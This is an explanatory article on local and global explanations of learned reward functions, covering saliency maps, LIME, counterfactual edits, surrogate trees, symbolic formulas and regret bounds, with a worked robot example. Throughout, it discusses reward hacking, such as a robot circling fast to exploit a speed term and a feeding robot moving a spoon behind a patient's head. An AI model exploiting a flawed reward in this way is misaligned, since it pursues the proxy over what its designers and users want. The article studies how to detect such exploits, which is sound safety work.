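# Local and global explanations of learned reward functions

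## What local and global explanations of a reward function are

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and the reward function is the rule that sets the reward. For many tasks nobody can write that rule down, so developers fit a model, usually a neural network, to human demonstrations, preferences or labels, and use its output as the reward. This model is a learned reward function, and it stands in for the true reward, the scoring that the designer or user wants. An explanation of a learned reward function describes how its output depends on its input, and is short enough for a person to read.

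Someone with a learned reward network may need to decide whether it rewards the wrong thing before training an agent on it. Training an agent and watching it may not settle the question, because bad behaviour can come from either the reward or the agent's training, as *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) points out. Outside the laboratory, the network can't be compared with the true reward either, since a team that could write down the true reward would not need to learn one. That leaves inspecting the network itself, which *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) recommends doing before deployment. This may be easier than inspecting the agent, because goals can be simpler than the means of reaching them. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* illustrates this with an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky,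 in which a passenger in a strange city cannot predict the driver's turns but can predict that the car will reach the airport.

### Rewards, returns and preferences

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$. The triple $(s,a,s')$ is a transition, and the reward function gives it a number, $R(s,a,s')$. A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for every state it gives a probability to each action. One run through the environment is a trajectory $\tau$, and its return is the sum of the rewards $r_t$ along the way, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later ones:

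$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_{t}.$$

Training adjusts a policy $\pi$ to increase its expected return, $J(\pi)$. Because a return is a sum of rewards, a small error in the reward can add up to a large error in the return if the agent can collect it at every step.

Many learned rewards come from pairwise preferences. In the procedure of Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a person watches two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marks one as better, or both as equally good. The reward network $\hat r$ scores every step of each clip. The sums of those scores give the probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2:

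$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It works like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gave a low probability to the choice the person made. The formula is still standard. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses it for agents' trajectories. A learned reward function that scores a language model's responses is usually called a reward model, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the formula as the canonical way to build one. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) notes that the model assumes the noise in people's choices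 has a particular structure.

The comparisons leave much about the reward undetermined, which matters when explaining the resulting network. The formula uses only the difference between the two clips' summed rewards. For clips of equal length, adding a constant to every step's reward leaves this difference unchanged, so the reward's zero point has no meaning. A single comparison also doesn't determine how a clip's total reward is divided among its steps.

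The data may also contain spurious features, which are inputs that correlate with the true reward without causing it. Michaud and colleagues give the example of a car whose dashboard light turns on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on human driving could learn to reward braking when the light is on, although the light is not why the driver braked.

### The two kinds, defined

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, a paper on imitating preference networks with logic programs, define both kinds of explanation in one scheme. Let $f$ be the black box, here the reward network, with input space $X$. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a class of candidate models such as rule sets or trees. For any model $T$ in the class, $L(T,f,A)$ measures how badly $T$ reproduces $f$ on a region $A$ of the input space, and $\Omega(T)$ measures how complicated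 $T$ is, for instance by its number of rules. Then $T$ explains $f$ on $A$ if

$$L(T,f,A)\le \inf_{T'\in\mathcal{T}}L(T',f,A)+\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Omega(T)\le\kappa .$$

In words, $T$ comes within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best imitation that the class allows, and it stays below a complexity limit $\kappa$. The choice of region does the rest:

- A **local explanation** at an input $x^*$ takes as its region the ball of radius $r$ around $x^*$, meaning all inputs within distance $r$ of it.
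- A **global explanation** takes the task-relevant region, for example all the inputs on which people intend to use the network.

A simple model that imitates a black box in this way is called a surrogate. Its fidelity is how closely it reproduces the black box's outputs on a stated set of inputs. Because a reward is a number, the natural measure is the mean squared difference between the surrogate's outputs and the black box's. A surrogate can satisfy the inequality above and still have low fidelity, because the inequality only requires it to imitate the network at least as well as the other models in its class, and they may all do so poorly. A surrogate's fidelity should therefore be reported alongside it.

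The "stated set of inputs" matters just as much. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines the error of an explanation as an average over a distribution of queries, so the error depends on which distribution is used. The right distribution is hard to find for a reward function because the task-relevant region should include the states that the trained agent will visit, and nobody knows which those are before training. A surrogate can match the network on every state in the preference data and still be very inaccurate on the states the agent ends up visiting.

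Fidelity in one region is also weak evidence of fidelity in another. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, observe that a feature can matter near one input but not overall, or the reverse, so local fidelity does not imply global fidelity. They add that global fidelity would imply local fidelity. This is true if the surrogate is close to the network everywhere, but not if its error is only small on average, because the error could still be large inside one small ball.

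A surrogate can match a model's outputs without reaching them in the same way. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity, agreement of outputs, from internal fidelity, agreement in how the two models reach them. The standard illustration comes from *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), in which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin imagines a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race could imitate the model well but misdescribe how it works. A surrogate of a reward network can go wrong in the same way. It might use the brake pedal where the network uses the dashboard light, and the mistake would stay hidden as long as the pedal and the light go together.

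### Explaining the reward at one input

A saliency map shows how strongly the output at one input responds to small changes in each part of that input. The gradient version goes back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, who used it on image classifiers. Near an input $x_0$ it replaces the network with a straight-line approximation, here written for a reward:

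$$R(x)\approx w^{\top}x+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial R}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}.$$

The map shows the size of each entry of $w$, pixel by pixel if the input is an image, and takes one backward pass through the network to compute. By the definition above, this is a linear surrogate for a ball whose radius shrinks to zero. Its weakness is therefore that the map is blank when the reward is flat around $x_0$, even if the reward jumps sharply a short distance away.

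An occlusion map makes larger changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur the image $I$ around one location $(i,j)$ and record how much the output moves. With $A(I)$ the blurred image, $M$ a soft mask centred on the location, and $\odot$ multiplication pixel by pixel, the score for a reward is

$$S(i,j)=\tfrac12\bigl(R(I)-R(I')\bigr)^2,\qquad I'=I\odot(1-M)+A(I)\odot M .$$

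Repeating this across the image gives a heat map. The blur removes information about exactly where an object is. A grey patch would do that too, but it would also add a new edge and colour. Greydanus and colleagues prefer blurring to gradients because a step along the gradient tends to produce an unrealistic image. Neither blur-based nor gradient-based maps keep the sign of the effect, so a bright region may be raising or lowering the reward. Rudin objects more generally that saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them.

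A local linear fit does keep the sign. The best-known method is LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues. It first describes the input by parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. It then switches random subsets of the parts off, runs the network on each altered input $z$, and fits a linear model $g$ to the outputs, giving more weight to the altered inputs that lie nearer the original $x$:

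$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}\bigl(R(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g).$$

Here $z'$ lists which parts are present, $D$ is a distance, and $\Omega$ limits the number of parts that $g$ may use. The user has to choose the width $\sigma$, which plays the role of the ball's radius. The user also has to choose the parts, and this choice can hide what the model relies on. For example, if a network labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, no list of present and absent patches will show that it relies on the sepia tone.

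A counterfactual edit runs the other way: it starts from a change in the output and asks which input would produce it. Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, hold the network fixed, pick a target output $y'$, and search for the nearest input $x'$ that reaches it:

$$\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\bigl(R(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x').$$

In practice, the search raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. The suggested distance $d$ favours changing few features, which makes the explanation easier to read. The new input must also be one that could occur, otherwise it is only an adversarial example. A feature that the edit leaves unchanged may still matter, because one counterfactual reveals only some of the dependencies. A person can instead edit the input by hand, as Michaud and colleagues do for rewards. They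 use saliency maps to form a hypothesis about the network and handmade inputs to test it, which works only if someone thinks of the right hypothesis.

### Explaining the whole range

The commonest global surrogate is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about single features that ends in leaves, each holding one number. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, describe the classic fitting procedure, known as CART. One collects inputs and labels each with the black box's own output, not with the true answer. The algorithm then tries every feature and every threshold and keeps the split that most reduces the variance of the labels,

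$$\mathrm{Var}(N)-\frac{n_L}{n}\mathrm{Var}(N_L)-\frac{n_R}{n}\mathrm{Var}(N_R),$$

where $N$ is the group of $n$ inputs before the split and $N_L$ and $N_R$ are the two groups after it. It repeats this inside each group until it reaches a stopping rule, and every leaf takes the mean label of its group.

Deep in the tree, the groups of inputs become small, so the splits become unreliable. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, address this by generating new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to a leaf and labeling those with the black box too. They draw the new inputs from a distribution fitted to the training data, so the tree is still most reliable on inputs similar to that data.

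A symbolic formula replaces the tree with an equation. The search, symbolic regression, looks through a set $\mathcal{G}$ of short expressions for the one that best matches the network on $n$ inputs:

$$\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(g(x_i)-R(x_i)\bigr)^2 .$$

The search for a formula typically uses a genetic algorithm, as *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) describes. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate formulas, discards the poor ones, and recombines and mutates the rest. A formula can express a smooth trend in one line where a tree needs many steps. It also returns values for inputs far from any used in the search, but the fitting process doesn't ensure that those values are accurate.

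### A tree that imitates a reward and a tree that is the reward

The term "reward tree" refers to two different things. One is the surrogate just described, where a network supplies the agent's reward and the tree describes the network. The other is a tree that supplies the reward itself, without a network. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) learns this second kind directly from human preferences, and the agent receives the reward of the leaf that its transition falls into. The method first uses the preference comparisons to estimate a return for each whole trajectory. It then sets each leaf's reward to an average of those estimates, giving more weight to trajectories that spent more time in the leaf.

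The surrogate can be unfaithful to the network. Rudin argues that it nearly always is, because if the tree matched the network perfectly, it could replace the network. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) present software that answers queries about decision trees of either sort, but they accept conclusions about a black box only where the surrogate's fidelity is high. Fidelity matters even more in a safety audit because, as Michaud and colleagues argue, the network may have failure modes that the simplified model does not capture.

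A tree that is itself the reward function is always faithful, because there is no separate model for it to misdescribe. It can still fail to match what people want, and it can grow too large to read. Reading it also doesn't give certain knowledge of any network, because a network trained on the same comparisons may have fitted them differently and made different errors. Using a tree instead of a network may also reduce performance, which *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) cites as a reason to explain networks after training.

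### What it means to predict an exploit

An exploit is behaviour that scores high on the learned reward and low on the true one. Researchers also call it reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make the underlying condition exact. A learned reward $\hat R$ and a true reward $R$ are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

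$$J_{\hat R}(\pi)<J_{\hat R}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{R}(\pi)>J_{R}(\pi'),$$

so that moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like progress and is a loss. Suppose a cleaning robot should value three rooms equally but has a reward that counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then beats cleaning the bedroom and kitchen by one point to nil, while the true score is one to two.

The condition is very easy to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, any two rewards that rank the policies differently are hackable unless one of them ranks all policies equal. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly, as occurring only when the optimised policy earns less true reward than some ordinary baseline policy, such as typical human driving. Under either definition, saying that a learned reward is imperfect does not predict an exploit. An explanation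 predicts an exploit if, before anyone trains the agent, it names the state or feature the agent will pursue, as in "This reward rises when the dashboard light is on".

Such a prediction can be correct about the reward but wrong about the agent's behaviour. Some changes to a reward alter its values without changing the best policy. The standard example is potential shaping, which adds a difference of state values. In silent misalignment, a wrong reward happens to produce good behaviour in the training setting, so the error goes unnoticed until the setting changes.

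Local and global explanations can miss different problems. A local explanation covers only the inputs someone chose to examine, and the available data may not include the states involved in a future exploit. A global explanation covers those states in principle, but a surrogate tree with few leaves may average a small high-reward region with the lower-reward inputs around it. If the reward function is itself a tree, one can at least find the leaf with the highest reward and check whether anything undesirable meets its conditions. No explanation of the reward can show whether an agent can reach the states in that leaf, because that depends on the environment.

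## A worked example: one small reward explained five ways

Consider a constructed example, small enough to work out every explanation by hand. A robot should go to a target and stay there. Its state has two features, the distance $d$ to the target and the robot's speed $v$, and the true reward is $R=-d$. Suppose that the people who compared clips of the robot slightly favoured fast movement, so that the network learned

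$$\hat R=-d+0.05\,v .$$

In the training data, distances are uniform between 0 and 4, and speeds are independently uniform between 0 and 2. The robot can reach a speed of 100 once an agent controls it.

### The exploit

On the training data, the learned reward looks almost perfect. The speed term never exceeds 0.1, while the distance term varies by 4. The learned and true rewards have a correlation of 0.9997, and they agree on which state is better in 99.2% of random pairs.

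This agreement does not hold above the speeds in the data. If the robot circles the target at a distance of 4 and a speed of 100, the learned reward is $-4+5=+1$ at every step, while resting on the target earns 0. The true rewards are $-4$ for circling and 0 for resting, so circling is an exploit. Each unit of distance subtracts as much learned reward as 20 units of speed add, so circling at a distance of 4 earns more than resting once the speed exceeds 80. Tighter circles earn even more if the robot can maintain its speed.

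An explanation predicts this exploit if it points to speed.

### Gradient and counterfactual edit

The gradient of the learned reward is $(-1,\ 0.05)$ at every state, so a saliency map would give distance a strength of 1 and speed a strength of 0.05. A local linear fit finds the same two numbers with their signs, because the reward is linear. Both explanations are exactly faithful, but a reader who ranks features by strength will conclude that speed matters 20 times less than distance.

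That ratio also depends on the units. Recording distance in centimetres instead of metres shrinks its gradient to $-0.01$ and makes speed look five times as important as distance, although the reward has not changed. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a model's output among its input features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that such scores have meaning only relative to choices like the reference point and neighbourhood size, and that researchers should report these choices with the scores.

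The result of a counterfactual edit depends on the requested reward. Suppose the robot is at rest at a distance of 4, where the learned reward is $-4$, and we search for the smallest total change that raises the reward to 0. Changing the distance alone takes 4 units and changing the speed alone takes 80, so the search moves the robot onto the target. This is what the designer wanted, so the edit doesn't reveal a problem. If we request a reward of $+1$ instead, changing the distance is not enough because it can only raise the reward to 0. The search must also add speed, and it returns a robot on the target with a speed of 20. The highest learned reward in the training data is 0.1, so requesting anything higher forces the edit outside the data, which in this example exposes the speed term.

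### Tree and formula

A tree chooses the split that most reduces the variance. Splitting a uniform group in half reduces it by $s^2/16$, where $s$ is how much the feature being split changes the reward across the group. For speed, $s$ is $0.05\times 2=0.1$ and the reduction is 0.000625. For distance, $s$ starts at 4 and the reduction is 1. The tree therefore splits on distance first, and continues to do so until $s$ for distance falls below 0.1.

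Halving the range of 4 repeatedly gives groups 0.25 wide at 16 leaves, 0.125 wide at 32 and 0.0625 wide at 64. Only then does speed offer the better split. At 16 leaves, the variance left inside each leaf is

$$\frac{0.25^2}{12}+\frac{0.1^2}{12}\approx 0.0060,$$

out of a total of 1.334. The share of the variance that the tree accounts for, its $R^2$, is about 0.995. By the usual measure of fidelity this is an excellent surrogate, and it does not mention speed.

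Growing the tree until it splits on speed does not reveal the exploit either. With 128 leaves, each group of distances has one leaf for speeds below 1 and another for speeds above 1. The upper leaf adds 0.075 for speed, the average speed contribution in its training data, even at a speed of 100, where the network adds 5. More leaves cannot fix this because every leaf outputs an average of training outputs. Those all lie between $-4$ and 0.1, so no tree of this kind can output $+1$.

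Random forests, which average many trees, have the same limit. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) notes that a forest's predictions always stay within the range of the training responses. In *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019), a forest that estimates planets' sizes predicted the same radius for GJ 357 b at every stellar mass above 1.6 times the Sun's. One remedy is to fit a straight line in each leaf instead of a constant. In the simulations of *Progression* (2024), forests of this type extrapolated linearly and fitted every test function significantly better than ordinary forests.

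The 16-leaf tree's flat extrapolation is a fault only because the tree is a surrogate. If the tree were itself the reward function, the agent would gain nothing by speeding up, so this exploit would not exist.

A linear formula fitted to the network's outputs recovers $-d+0.05v$ exactly, and it gives the correct value of $+1$ for the exploit. The table compares the formula with the 16-leaf tree.

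| State | True reward | Learned reward | 16-leaf tree | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At rest on the target ($d=0$, $v=0$) | 0 | 0 | −0.075 | 0 |
| Edge of the training data ($d=4$, $v=2$) | −4 | −3.9 | −3.825 | −3.9 |
| Exploit ($d=4$, $v=100$) | −4 | +1 | −3.825 | +1 |

The formula's success depends on two things that a real audit can't take for granted. The first is that the search keeps the speed term. The shorter formula $0.05-d$ has an $R^2$ of 0.9994 on the training data, so dropping speed barely reduces fidelity. Even a mild preference for short formulas would therefore remove the only term that matters for the exploit.

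The other is that the network continues in a straight line. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that, along any direction away from the origin, the output of a network built from ReLU units approaches a straight line. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. The proof covers two-layer networks in an idealised limit of infinite width and very small training steps, and experiments with other depths and widths showed the same behaviour. However, the slope of that line can be wrong. The paper guarantees the correct slope only when the target is linear and the training data extend in every direction from the origin. In experiments where the data covered only some directions, for example only positive values of an input, the errors were much larger. Distance and speed are both positive here, so the guarantee does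 not apply. A network trained on such data might reward a speed of 100 with more than 5, or with less. The formula's $+1$ is therefore only a prediction, which can be checked by running the network on that state.

### Sensitivity times reachable range

The gradient becomes more useful after one multiplication. For a linear reward, the most that an agent can gain from feature $j$ is

$$\left|\frac{\partial \hat R}{\partial x_j}\right|\times\bigl(\text{range of } x_j \text{ that the agent can reach}\bigr).$$

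This is $1\times 4=4$ for distance and $0.05\times 100=5$ for speed, so speed is now the more important feature. The result no longer depends on the units, because a change of units that shrinks the gradient stretches the range by the same factor.

The range has to be the one the agent can reach. With the range in the training data, speed scores only $0.05\times 2=0.1$ and again looks negligible. Both rankings can be right, because one measures what separates good states from bad ones in the data and the other measures what an agent could gain by pushing a feature as far as possible.

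The product also shows when a small error in the reward is harmless. If the robot's motors limited it to a speed of 10, speed could add at most 0.5 to the reward, so circling would be worthwhile only within half a unit of the target. At a speed of 100, the potential gain exceeds the full penalty for staying at a distance of 4. The size of an exploit thus depends on sensitivity multiplied by reachable range. Only the sensitivity comes from the reward network, so the range has to be found from the environment, for instance from a motor's limits or a trial run. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports the same combination in a simulated robot arm, whose learned reward had only a slight positive gradient for joint speeds that could become very large.

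### A jump and a missing sign

The product works because the example has the same slope everywhere. Two other constructed rewards show how it can fail.

Suppose first that a reward for flying an aircraft is 1 above some threshold altitude and 0 below it. The gradient is zero at every altitude except the threshold, where it is undefined. The saliency map and the product of gradient and range therefore both suggest that altitude doesn't matter. A decision tree recovers the reward exactly with one split if the data include altitudes on both sides of the threshold.

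A trained network usually turns such a jump into a steep ramp with nearly flat stretches on either side. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar case, $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$. Between $x=0$ and $x=1$ the output rises by 0.993, but the gradient at $x=1$ is only 0.034. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) points out that a large, discrete step avoids this problem because it crosses the flat region. Integrated gradients also avoids it. This method averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the input in question, then multiplies the average by the change in the input. With a single feature, the result equals the difference between the outputs at the two ends of the path, which can also be found by running the network twice.

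Now suppose that the true reward is $-|x|$, where $x$ is the robot's position relative to the target, and that every training example has $x$ above 0. A network can fit these data perfectly by learning $-x$. At $x=1$ both functions have the value $-1$ and the gradient $-1$. A tree or formula fitted on the training range would also be the same for both, because $|x|$ equals $x$ there. Multiplying the gradient by the reachable range doesn't help, since it flags the correct reward as well as the wrong one. Only an edit that moves the robot past the target distinguishes them, because at $x=-1$ the learned reward is $+1$ and the true reward is $-1$. An agent trained on $-x$ would reach the target and keep going, which is how a feeding robot in Tien and colleagues' experiments moved its spoon behind the patient's head.

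In both examples, the edit that exposes the exploit lies outside the training data. Much of the literature on explanation treats such edits as a fault. Sarpong and Commey note that a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs is extrapolation, and that the principled fix is to keep the altered inputs close to the data. This is sensible for an image classifier that will only receive ordinary photographs. For a reward function, it would rule out $v=100$ and $x=-1$, which are states that the agent can reach and has a reason to seek. The edits should be limited to physically possible states, whether or not they resemble the data.

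*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives theoretical support for testing the network directly. It considers methods, such as integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the change in output from a reference input, and whose scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the separate scores. It proves that, for moderately rich classes of models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at tasks like identifying spurious features. It also shows that running the model many times can work better once the task is precisely defined. The $-x$ example needed only one run, at a negative position.

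### Why a low average error does not bound the loss

The robot's reward was accurate on its training data but still led to a bad policy. This can happen whenever optimisation moves the agent to states that are rare or absent in the data. Theorists measure the damage by regret, which is how much less true reward a policy gets than a better one.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general result for language models. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a model writes $N$ responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's average squared error over the responses that the language model normally writes:

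$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\bigl[(\hat r(y)-r^*(y))^2\bigr].$$

For any $\varepsilon$ up to 1/4, there are cases where the average error is at most $\varepsilon$ but the regret is at least about $\varepsilon\sqrt N$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Regret can therefore grow with the amount of search even when the average error stays fixed.

A short calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the reward model overrates a fraction $p$ of responses by an amount $e$ and is right about the others. Its average squared error is $pe^2=\varepsilon^2$, so $e=\varepsilon/\sqrt p$, and rarer mistakes can be larger without raising the average. A search through $N$ responses will probably find mistakes as rare as one in $N$, which can be as large as $\varepsilon\sqrt N$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 10,000 responses, the error can be as large as 1. In the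 robot example, the squared error at a speed of 100 is 25, which is 7,500 times its average on the training data.

This failure is specific to picking the top score, and Huang and colleagues give a more cautious selection rule whose guarantee does not get worse as $N$ grows. But they also prove that, in the worst case, any selection rule has regret of at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, where $C$ measures how much more often a good policy writes its responses than the original model does. Regret can therefore still be high when the average error is low, if good responses are rare in the data used to measure that error.

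More data from the same source may not solve the problem. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example with four actions, in which people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the true reward is linear in known features. A policy that takes the action with the highest learned reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the reward is learned from. The learned reward becomes accurate for the comparisons in the data, but the policy can still choose a rarely compared action whose learned reward is too high. If the policy first lowers each action's learned reward in proportion to its uncertainty, the loss shrinks towards zero as the data grow.

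Guarantees in the other direction need a condition on coverage, meaning that the data include the states which the optimised agent will visit. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, define a distance between rewards called EPIC. It removes potential shaping from both rewards and then measures how far their correlation over a chosen set of transitions falls short of 1. For finite sets of states and actions they prove that

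$$J_R(\pi^*_R)-J_R(\pi^*_{\hat R})\ \le\ \frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R).$$

The left side is the regret of the policy that is optimal for $\hat R$. The condition is that neither optimal policy makes any transition, at any time step, more than $K$ times as often as it occurs in the chosen set. For the robot, the EPIC distance on the training data is only about 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the data contain no speeds near 100, so no finite $K$ satisfies the condition even if we divide the states into a finite grid, and the theorem gives no bound.

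*STARC* (2023) argues that this bound covers the wrong type of regret. People usually want to know how much reward they might lose relative to the total available, and the paper proves that EPIC does not bound this. No distance between rewards can prove that harm will follow, either. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. All policies then earn the same reward, so optimizing a completely wrong reward function does no harm.

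The theorem in *Correlated Proxies* shows how far an agent can safely move from familiar behaviour. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that produced the data, let $r$ be the correlation between the learned and true rewards on the state–action pairs that $\pi_0$ visits, and let $\sigma$ be each reward's standard deviation there. For any policy $\pi$ that visits only pairs which $\pi_0$ also visits,

$$\frac{J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{J_{\hat R}(\pi)-J_{\hat R}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\hat R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

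Here $J$ is an average reward per step, with later steps discounted. The term $\chi^2$ measures how much the two policies' visits differ. It is the ratio of $\pi$'s visit frequency to $\pi_0$'s, averaged over the visits of $\pi$, minus 1.

Suppose the robot spends all its time within 0.004 of the target, at speeds spread evenly between 0 and 2. These states cover a thousandth of the training region, so $\chi^2=999$. The learned reward improves by 1.73 standard deviations and the penalty is 0.79, which guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.94. The actual improvement is 1.73. At a speed of 100 there is no guarantee, because $\pi_0$ never goes that fast.

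Newer work keeps the same kind of condition. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) states its regret guarantees in terms of coverage. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) notes that if the data miss a direction in feature space that the best policy uses, no choice of which examples to label can make up for it.

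## The same model explained locally and globally: two direct comparisons

Two studies each explain their learned models with both a local and a global method. In one study the models are reward functions, and in the other they are neural networks that predict which of two recipes a person prefers.

### Trusting an explanation when two rankings agree

Russell and Santos (2019), in *Explaining Reward Functions in Markov Decision Processes*, fit decision trees to a reward function and rank its features in two ways. According to Michaud and colleagues, the method uses Gini importance to rank features over all states and LIME to rank them at a single state. If the two rankings correlate well, Russell and Santos trust the features as an explanation of the reward.

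Gini importance credits each feature with the variance that its splits remove. For a tree fitted to $n$ states, the importance of feature $j$ is

$$I_j=\sum_{N\ \text{splits on}\ j}\frac{n_N}{n}\,\Delta(N),$$

where $n_N$ is the number of states that reach node $N$ and $\Delta(N)$ is the reduction in variance there. The scores are usually rescaled to add up to 1.

The rule fails on the robot from the worked example, whose learned reward is $-d+0.05v$. The 16-leaf tree never splits on speed, so distance has an importance of 1 and speed has 0. LIME also ranks distance first, whether it explains the tree, where speed gets a weight of 0, or the network at a typical training state such as $d=2$ and $v=1$. The rankings correlate perfectly either way, so an explanation that leaves out the exploit passes the rule. A tree with 128 leaves gives speed an importance of about 0.0005, which doesn't change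 the order. Both rankings come from the same training states, so they miss the same things.

Rankings can also disagree when both are right. Suppose the robot has a gripper whose setting $g$ runs from −1 (open) to 1 (closed), with all settings equally common in the data. The learned reward is $-d$, except within 0.2 of the target, where it is $-d+2g$. Only 5% of the training states are that close. The gripper accounts for less than 5% of the variance in the reward, so its importance in a fully grown tree is below 0.05 and distance ranks first. At $d=0.1$ and $g=0.5$, however, the reward has a slope of −1 for distance and 2 for the gripper, so the gripper ranks first in a local linear fit. The correlation between the rankings is −1, so under the rule the explanation should not be trusted.

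The disagreement is useful here. An agent trained on this reward will spend nearly all its time close to the target, where closing the gripper adds up to 2 to the reward at each step. If the designer didn't want the gripper closed, that is an exploit. The local ranking at the target points to it, and so do the tree's leaves, since the one with the highest reward covers states near the target with the gripper closed. The global ranking hides the problem because it weights each state by how common it is in the data.

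Developers can also produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to a network's training objective, with an adjustable weight. If someone trained a reward network this way, a high correlation between rankings would partly reflect that weight.

Michaud and colleagues object to the method because a simplified model may omit the flaw that a safety check is meant to find. If the tree has dropped a term, comparing rankings cannot recover it.

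### Logic programs fitted to recipe preferences

Fossemò and colleagues use the same kind of surrogate and the same fidelity score for both local and global explanations, so their results are easier to compare. They asked 54 people to sort 21 recipes each, drawn from 100 popular recipes on an Italian cooking website. Each person sorted ten at a time, in three rounds that shared many recipes. When the rounds contradicted each other on a pair, the researchers labelled it "uncertain". This gave 210 labelled pairs per person, about 17% of them uncertain. The researchers then trained a separate network for each person to predict the labels from features such as ingredients, preparation methods and difficulty. The networks predicted the correct label for about 83% of held-out pairs.

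These networks take two recipes and pick a winner or a tie, so they are not quite reward functions, which score each input separately. The explanations look more like reward functions, because each is a short logic program, learned by a system called ILASP, that assigns every recipe a cost. The recipe with the lower cost wins. The program's constraints raise or lower the cost in proportion to a feature's value. Constraints have priority levels, and a lower level counts only if the recipes tie on all the levels above it. One such program first penalises dairy in first courses, then stewing, and only after that favours difficult recipes, meat and vegetables.

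For a **global** explanation, the researchers drew random pairs of recipes, labelled them with the network, and had ILASP learn a program of at most five constraints. They tested it on 105 other pairs. For a **local** explanation, they took one pair, the query, and made copies with random noise added to the features of both recipes. The network labelled the copies, and ILASP learned a program from them, giving priority to those nearest the query. They tested the program on the query, which was not in its training data. They repeated this for 100 queries per person at four noise levels, with more noise covering a larger region around the query.

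The researchers ran these tests for the ten people whose networks were most accurate. The table gives averages for programs learned from 105 labelled pairs, after the number of features was cut from 48 to 15.

| Region | Fidelity | Constraints per program | Agreement with the person's ratings | Seconds per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs (global) | 73.7% | 4.9 | 61.0% | 971 |
| Noise of 1 | 65.8% | 2.6 | 62.0% | 960 |
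| Noise of 0.1 | 86.1% | 1.4 | 64.1% | 192 |
| Noise of 0.01 | 96.8% | 1.1 | 58.8% | 4 |
| Noise of 0.001 | 98.1% | 1.0 | 58.1% | 4 |

As the region grew, the local programs became longer and less faithful. In the largest region they were less faithful than the global program, and the same happened with 45 training pairs (64.6% against 68.2%). This may be because heavy noise creates recipes unlike any in the network's training data, and the network's answers for those recipes may follow no simple rule.

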